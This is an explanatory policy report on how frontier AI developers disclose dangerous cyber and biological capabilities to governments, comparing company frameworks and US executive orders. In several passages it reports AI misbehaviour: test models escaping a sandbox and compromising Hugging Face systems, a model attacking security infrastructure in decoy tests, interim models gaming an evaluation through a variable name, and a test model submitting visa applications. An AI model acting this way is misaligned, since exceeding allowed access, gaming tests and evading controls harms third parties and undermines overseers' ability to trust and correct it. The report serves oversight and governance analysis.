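# Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities to Governments: Early Model Access and Company Safety Frameworks

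## What developers report to governments, and how the practice began

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and they test each model for dangerous abilities during development. Governments are particularly interested in whether a model can find and exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Since 2023, several developers have, mostly voluntarily, shared their test results with governments and let government staff try new models before public release.

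The two public bodies that matter most here are CAISSI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's official page for the unit, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical-weapons risks. UK AISI is a government research organisation that dates from 2023, and it studied more than 30 leading AI systems in roughly its first two years.

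OpenAI went through the full sequence in 2026 with a model called GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed this on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert judgement that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its own safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to work with government agencies to test the model.

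By September 1 OpenAI was no longer hedging. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) found that Astra did meet the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the Trump administration had reviewed the model before its release, under a voluntary framework that may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House does not plan to publish that framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much testing the review involved.

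The British results are easier to inspect. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that Astra and a successor both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had no deliberately planted way in, but it also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get out of them.

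### Statements, access and incidents

Three kinds of communication between a developer and a government are easy to confuse. A self-report is the developer's own statement about what its model can do. It can come early and include things that no outsider would find, such as how the model behaved halfway through training, but the government has to take it on trust. Model access lets government staff check the model themselves by running tests they choose. In an incident report, the developer tells the authorities or the public about something that went wrong.

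A government agency can be briefed on a model without being able to examine it, as reportedly happened in April 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had built Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for public release because of its hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had been briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead US agency for cyber defence, on the model's risks and benefits. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported that CISA did not have the model, although some other agencies were already using it.

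An agency can also have access to a model and use it as a tool without checking what the developer said about it. By June CISA had Mythos Preview, but an official told Defense One (2026) that the White House cyber office had not yet set clear parameters for its use. Federal technology staff were interested in using the model to find vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to want it.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. AISI reported that it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. AISI had run the same test on OpenAI's models, so it could compare Mythos Preview with them, which is difficult for a developer that mostly tests its own products.

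The best-known incident report of 2026 concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, after they were mistakenly given internet access.

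Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said so when it announced the model's capabilities. Incident reports and capability reports call for different responses. After an incident, the authorities need to know who suffered damage and whether the danger is over. A capability report comes before anyone has been harmed, when the decision is whether and how to release the model. Still, an incident can change how a developer tests its models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and then built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of those tests, while Astra did so in none.

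### How a framework turns test results into decisions

OpenAI's Critical level comes from its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks make what the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that the company has defined in advance, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. For Astra, the safeguards applied during development as well as at release. They included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the files that make up the model, and automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning for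 risky behaviour.

A developer runs capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, to find out whether the "if" holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes several. One, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. A grader gives partial credit for progress and full marks for getting the target to run code of the attacker's choice.

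Astra scored 100%. OpenAI doubted that figure because the flaws were old enough to have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence closest to the threshold came from tests in which human experts had Astra attack real, widely used software and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra compromised a browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to compromise the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

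Irregular, an outside security company that OpenAI engaged to test Astra, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These findings do not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because results depend on which targets the testers choose and on elicitation, the effort they put into bringing out a model's full ability. In its own trials, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subordinate agents. Irregular's results appeared with the system card two days after the September 1 announcement, so a government official who had only the announcement would have read about the browser and the operating system but not about Irregular's results.

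Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help: training it to refuse, filtering out harmful answers, and monitoring accounts. They can hide a capability almost completely. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks in its ordinary form. The same model completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting with looser limits for vetted security professionals. A tester with only the ordinary version would mostly have measured OpenAI's safeguards, learning very little about what Astra could do if someone got past them. Government testers therefore often want a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some of the protections removed.

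OpenAI's two announcements also make different kinds of claim. In August the company said only that it could not rule the capability out. On September 1 it made a rule-in claim, that the model has the capability, and one well-documented success is strong evidence for such a claim. A rule-out claim is harder to support, because a model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its limits, such as poor tools or too little computing time. Developers have therefore begun to add safeguards when they cannot rule a capability out, even without proof that the model has it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons.

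These doubts are unlikely to fade as models improve. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI found a small example in a protein-binding test that was meant to hide how many of the five candidates were correct. Some interim versions of the model inferred the number from a variable name in the test environment that included the words "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

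### From the White House commitments to the first agreements

Developers first made promises to a government about testing in July 2023, before they had any of these arrangements in place. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments. The US government did not yet have a dedicated body to receive such information or run its own tests.

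In November 2023, at the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute and the United States announced one within NIST. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents that change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The center became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

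Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which turned part of the practice into a legal duty. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would just cross the line:

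6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), developers above that line had to notify the government of their plans to train such a model and outline how they would reduce the hazards. They also had to disclose findings on threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication from red-team exercises, in which testers play the part of an attacker.

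A computing threshold is convenient because a company knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it, but the threshold is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required companies to run specific evaluations or to report that a particular capability had emerged. The order required a form of self-reporting but gave the government no general right to test the models itself.

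At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish its own framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. Most of the others took longer. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

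The US government gained access in August 2024, when its institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These let institute staff examine major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, but they stayed in place after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the federal reporting rule. Further US agreements followed in 2026, as did Executive Order 14409, under which the government designates models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

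A developer still writes its own thresholds, runs the first tests and decides when to release, and in the United States the government sees the model mostly because the company has agreed to show it. How does such access fit with a safety framework that the company can rewrite? What does a company gain or lose by giving officials early access, when a bad result might delay a product and a good one might reassure customers? How far can a few weeks of government testing verify a developer's claims, particularly a claim that a model cannot do something?

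## Deciding which capabilities to report: thresholds and disclosure clauses in company frameworks

A company uses a capability threshold to decide when to strengthen its safeguards. Whether it must also tell a government is a separate question, and a framework can cover safeguards in detail while containing very little about reporting to officials. Anyone judging a framework as a reporting commitment has to find the disclosure clause, if there is one, and check what triggers disclosure, who in the company decides that the trigger has occurred, what the company sends, and by when. The verb also matters, because "we will share" is a promise, "we aim to share" is an intention, and "we may share" only describes something the company was already free to do.

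### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known ones, and helping well-funded teams develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage if inclined to, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. None covers hacking, even though Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from public release in April because of its hacking skill.

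Anthropic does not promise to notify a government agency when a model reaches any of these thresholds. Its closest commitment covers new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Anthropic firmly promises that it will then identify the most worrying routes to an attack, write policy recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. It could keep this promise without sending any test results or revealing which model had crossed the threshold.

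Most of what Anthropic discloses under the policy goes to the public. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering the evidence on its models' capabilities, the safeguards in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Government officials can read these documents with the same redactions as the public. At least 200 employees and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers see the full Risk Report, apart from rare legal redactions. The policy does not entitle government agencies to that version, but it does not prevent Anthropic from choosing a government institute as a reviewer.

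Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The report needs approval from both bodies only when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

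The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. They cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The framework also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to warn that a model may reach one before its next full assessment.

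Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's framework has a clause specifically about governments. The clause applies only to models at a critical level. If the company judges that such a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with appropriate authorities where doing so will make frontier AI safer. This information may include the model's characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and the company's plans for reducing the risk. The clause has no deadline and doesn't specify an agency.

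OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model gives the clearest evidence of when it tells officials about such capabilities. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Officials therefore heard about Astra while OpenAI was still uncertain whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

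OpenAI had already done something similar in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology and it publicly outlined how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding testing. The two cases suggest that OpenAI tends to disclose early, which is encouraging, but it could stop doing so without amending any document.

Some reporting commitments are in other documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union and covers model reporting and incident response. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements separately. The voluntary frameworks therefore show only part of what a government will receive, but they contain the commitments a company makes beyond what the law requires.

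| Source of the commitment | Trigger | Who decides | What goes to whom | Deadline | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4, new chemical or biological weapons | A model can replace scarce experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, through the Risk Report | Threat routes and policy recommendations, to policymakers | None | Will |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4, regular Risk Reports | The calendar | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Redacted risk assessment, to the public | Every 3–6 months | Will |
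| Anthropic, policy 3.4, models in internal use | Significantly greater risk of sabotage or automated research | Not named for this clause | Analysis of the model's risks, to the public | 30 days after the finding | Will |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 | A critical level, plus an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Not named | Relevant information, to appropriate government authorities | None | Aim to |
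| OpenAI, announcement of August 7, for Astra only | Critical cyber capability not ruled out | Not named | Cooperation on testing, with relevant government agencies | None | Will |

### How Google DeepMind could follow its clause and stay silent

Google DeepMind's clause is the only one in the table that is part of a standing framework and directs information about a dangerous model to a government. But the company could easily comply with it without sending anything. If a future Gemini model reached the critical level for cyberattacks during development, Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the risk was material while the model was still inside the company. Its framework treats background checks and access restrictions as already dealing with misuse by insiders, and for misuse thresholds it requires deployment safeguards only before external release. The company could reasonably conclude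 that an unreleased model, kept under good security, posed no material risk to the public.

Google DeepMind allows an external release only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. By then the model would have refusals, monitoring and other safeguards, so the risk would no longer be unmitigated. The model could therefore stay above a critical threshold from training to public release without ever meeting the conditions for telling a government.

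Astra, which OpenAI released with safeguards despite its Critical rating, followed roughly that path. Under Google DeepMind's clause, OpenAI would have had a decent argument for telling officials nothing. The clause would matter mostly after a failure, such as someone stealing a copy of a model or users finding a reliable way around its safeguards after release.

Competitors' models could make disclosure even less likely. When Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk of a release, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival has already released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, the framework treats the added risk as probably low. This may be a sensible test for release decisions, but it is a poor one for reporting, because a government tracking how widely a capability has spread would want to hear from the second and third companies to reach it as well as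 the first.

The clause has some justification. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that risk assessment involves subjective judgement, and a company may have good reasons not to send details of a dangerous capability to an agency that cannot protect them. The company can also share more than the clause requires, and it notes elsewhere in the framework that it may engage governments to inform its development and release decisions. So the clause allows the company not to report, but does not make that likely. But an official who has heard nothing cannot tell whether no model has reached a critical level or whether one has and Google DeepMind considers the risk mitigated.

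The framework does not identify who makes that judgement. Its governance section states that responsibilities are clearly defined but names no office that holds them. A staff member at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, criticises this in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The section leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. An agency would not know whom to ask whether the disclosure clause applied to a particular model.

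The clause's wording has also barely changed. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described the same conditions (a critical level and an "unmitigated and material risk") and the same aim of sharing information. The company has since revised its thresholds, security levels and assessment process, but it has not tightened the clause.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Other companies also leave themselves discretion, as Google DeepMind does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing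 them, treating them, and governance. The governance group covers transparency, decision-making, audit and board oversight.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because they measure young policies against industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion. At least one company had already put each of those practices in writing, so the others could not easily argue that the practices were impossible.

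The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company combining the best existing practices would have scored 75%. A company can decide who contacts a government agency without the new research that testing a model for biological risk may require. Stelling and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the gap, which is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries.

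They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, scoring 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero. If a framework doesn't establish who is responsible for risk, it is probably also unclear who is responsible for carrying out its disclosure clause.

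Vague wording may protect a company legally. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that wrote "we will notify the government within five days" and took six would clearly have missed its commitment. It is much harder to show that a company failed to aim for a deadline. The law is meant to make companies keep their commitments, but it may also encourage them to make weaker ones.

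The study is a limited guide to what companies actually tell governments, because the researchers scored only what companies had written. A company that briefs officials without having promised to gets no credit for it, and a company that breaks a promise still gets credit for having made it. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and amended it four more times by July, and Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework in April, so their scores describe documents that are no longer in force. A new score for Anthropic could be higher or lower. Its rewrite added the Risk Reports, which should count in its favour on transparency. But it also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the company no longer commits to meeting the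 stricter standard regardless of what its competitors do.

OpenAI also promises to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (published August 18, 2026). The announcement mentions involving external organisations and sharing more of what the company learns, but makes no specific promise about notifying governments.

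### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its planned public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed from current models.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. The acceleration test can rest on an expectation, since the company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

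Doubling the rate of progress means getting two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold gain:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company progressing at double the normal rate would achieve that gain in a single year. This is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

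Anthropic had changed the definition several times in the months before it declared the threshold met. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In April it clarified that "double" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' output. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

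These changes look like honest attempts to define something that is hard to measure, and Anthropic published each of them. But they would still be a problem for a government relying on a promise to report when a model crosses the threshold, because the company can change what counts as crossing it. A safer promise would also require the company to report changes to the definition made while a model is close to the threshold.

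Companies file these documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, so a federal agency had received the statement by November 10. But companies make these filings under securities law, which exists to inform investors. The statement does not show whether Anthropic also told CAISI or UK AISI, which have staff who could assess the claim, or whether it told them before investors found out. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to tell either of them at any point.

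The policy does require more public explanation. Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic classes it as "highly capable". If Anthropic redacts a Risk Report covering such a model so heavily that outsiders could not judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must examine the report. The reviewer receives it within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already published an assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on November 5. The formal process, however, depends on the next Risk Report. The 30-day period for analysing a model in internal use starts only when Anthropic identifies a particular model that poses the greater risk, so an expectation about future models may not start it.

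Google DeepMind's comparable threshold would have produced a different result. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than historical rates. If Google DeepMind expected an acceleration next year but had not yet seen one, the model would not have reached the critical level, and the company's clause about informing governments would not apply. Anthropic's definition gives earlier warning but comes with no duty to pass the warning to a government.

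### When a clause should take effect

Someone drafting a disclosure clause has to choose whether the company reports when a model crosses a threshold or when it gets close. OpenAI reported on Astra on August 7, which gave officials 27 days before the release, nearly all of the 30 days that the administration's voluntary framework allows for access. If it had waited until September 1, when it was sure, they would have had two days.

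The drawback of early reporting is that companies may soon have to report almost every new model because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. They already cannot do so for several models where biological weapons are concerned. An agency that received the same notice about every release would learn little from the later ones. Companies can reduce this problem by including in each notice which tests the model passed, which it failed, and what they will do next to determine whether it has the capability. Google DeepMind's list of what it may share, which includes test designs, test results, and plans for reducing the risk, would be a reasonable template if the company were committed to sharing that information.

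An alternative is to tie the reporting duty to something more definite than a company's doubts, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which are designed to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. At present, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company follows an internal response plan, which may involve only moving the threshold if the company decides the model is still far from dangerous. That is understandable for an internal tool, but if a government relied on the alerts, the company would need to report the original alert before moving the threshold.

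The drafter must also decide whether the duty applies before a company uses a model internally or only before it releases one. Release is simpler because it has a clear date and the company has usually finished its tests by then. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, though it may exempt low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers. A government disclosure clause that depends on the assessment's result may therefore not be triggered until release is near.

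But some of the risks arise well before release. The models that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems were being tested at the time. OpenAI later concluded that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and it tightened controls on training as well as on release. A clause tied to release would also fail to cover a model that a company uses internally but never releases. Nearly all of the danger from AI that automates research comes from internal use, since a company could greatly speed up its own work without selling the model to anyone.

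Reporting before internal use also has drawbacks. A developer produces many versions of a model during training, and early results may be a poor guide to the finished one. Officials could spend scarce time on versions the company later discards. A practical compromise would be to require notice when a company first gives a model substantial autonomy or access to important internal systems, and again before release. Anthropic already applies a similar threshold to its Risk Reports, which must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

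A clause that took these points into account might read: "We will notify CAISI and UK AISI within three working days of first concluding that we cannot rule out that a threshold has been met, whether or not we plan to release a model, and again when we reach a firm conclusion." This clause would have covered Astra in August. It would also have covered Anthropic's declaration in November, because it refers to a threshold being met without specifying a model. It would not have covered Mythos Preview's hacking skills, because it applies only to capabilities for which the company has set a threshold, and Anthropic has none for cyber.

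## Choosing the channel: voluntary agreements and legal duties

A developer can report a dangerous capability to several bodies, but they do not all receive the same things. CAISI and UK AISI can test the model, but only if the developer agrees. California and the European Union can fine a developer that fails to report, but they mostly receive documents. Since June 2026, US security agencies have also had their own review, with access to models under rules the White House has not published. Reporting to one of these bodies does not usually satisfy another, so a developer may have to deal with nearly all of them over a single model.

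### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

CAISSI's predecessor signed the first US agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On May 5, 2026, the center, then still called CAISI, announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new versions "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records what two parties intend to do without binding them as a contract would.

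The agreements cover research with the companies as well as testing before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on advanced models not yet available to the public. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing matters most for weapons, where a tester may need secret knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker.

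The commerce secretary has also made the center the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. The center is therefore the obvious place for a developer with an agreement to report first, and it covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks.

But NIST's announcement sets no deadline for developers to hand over a model, does not define which models count, and includes no penalty for withholding one. It describes the benefits as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a bad result does not oblige anyone to delay a release. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among the five companies.

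### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after a delay. On May 20, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report that officials had briefed companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Trump might sign the next day. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, includes the verdict that "practically the same document was signed anyway". That fairly describes the order's structure, but drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model before release, and the final order allows up to 30.

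The review is in section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the process. NIST, CAISI's parent body, is only one of the offices they had to consult.

The agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because public test material can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra, and secrecy reduces that risk. But a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model will qualify, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

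The NSA director decides whether a model is covered by the order, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and others from the defence department. The order does not name NIST among them, although NIST's CAISI has more experience testing unreleased commercial models than most agencies. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

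Designation under the order depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, and its developer would have to take it to CAISSI instead. The process also relies on developers coming forward, because the order describes a voluntary framework in which they "would be able to" ask whether a model under development qualifies. The NSA could presumably test a model after its public release, but that would be too late to serve the review's main purpose.

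A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on March 31 and to everyone on April 30. Government access could begin on March 1, 60 days before the public release. The order is unclear about which date counts if the developer skips the partner stage.

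Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full period, which seems prudent for any model likely to be strong at hacking.

The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But its final section states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer worried that an official might leak its model should therefore get those protections into a signed agreement.

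Developers and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners that get early access, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The government's role has looked larger than that word suggests. On June 25, before the framework existed, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

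The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the government would have to explicitly approve OpenAI's and Anthropic's partner lists. The companies had previously chosen their partners themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. A company could probably refuse without breaking any rule in the order, but it would be refusing a government that had just blocked two of Anthropic's models over national security concerns.

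Section 3 of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model, but this limits only what officials can do under that section. The Commerce Department had other powers and used export controls to restrict Anthropic, while the request to OpenAI came from the White House. KEYT reported in June that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form", which is roughly accurate.

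### What is known of the August framework

The 60-day period ended on August 1. Two days later the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

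The order makes the benchmark classified, but not the framework. The White House chose not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who described those meetings to Axios. By their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two. That sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold, but it may be a loose summary of the same test. A developer whose model is dangerous mainly in biology would need to ask whether the test is actually broader.

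The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. It also explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This leaves a large gap, because testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add filters, close accounts or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion would do less harm if open models always stayed far behind the closed ones that the government had already examined, but the framework does not seem to depend on that.

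During the review, the framework would limit which employees could use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. The results then apply to something close to the finished product, but sharing late leaves little time to fix problems, and the government learns nothing about the earlier months, when the company may already be using the model internally.

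A developer can partly avoid this problem by sending a written report early and the model later, as OpenAI did when it told officials about Astra while still unsure of its capabilities. Smaller developers have a more basic problem, because companies that officials did not invite to the August meetings had not seen the rules, and those with less advanced systems seemed likely to stay outside the framework. Smaller developers would do better to approach CAISSI.

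### The federal demand for incident reports

The Trump administration became stricter about incidents in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and none of its systems were compromised. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then announced that notification and remedies were mandatory for all AI companies.

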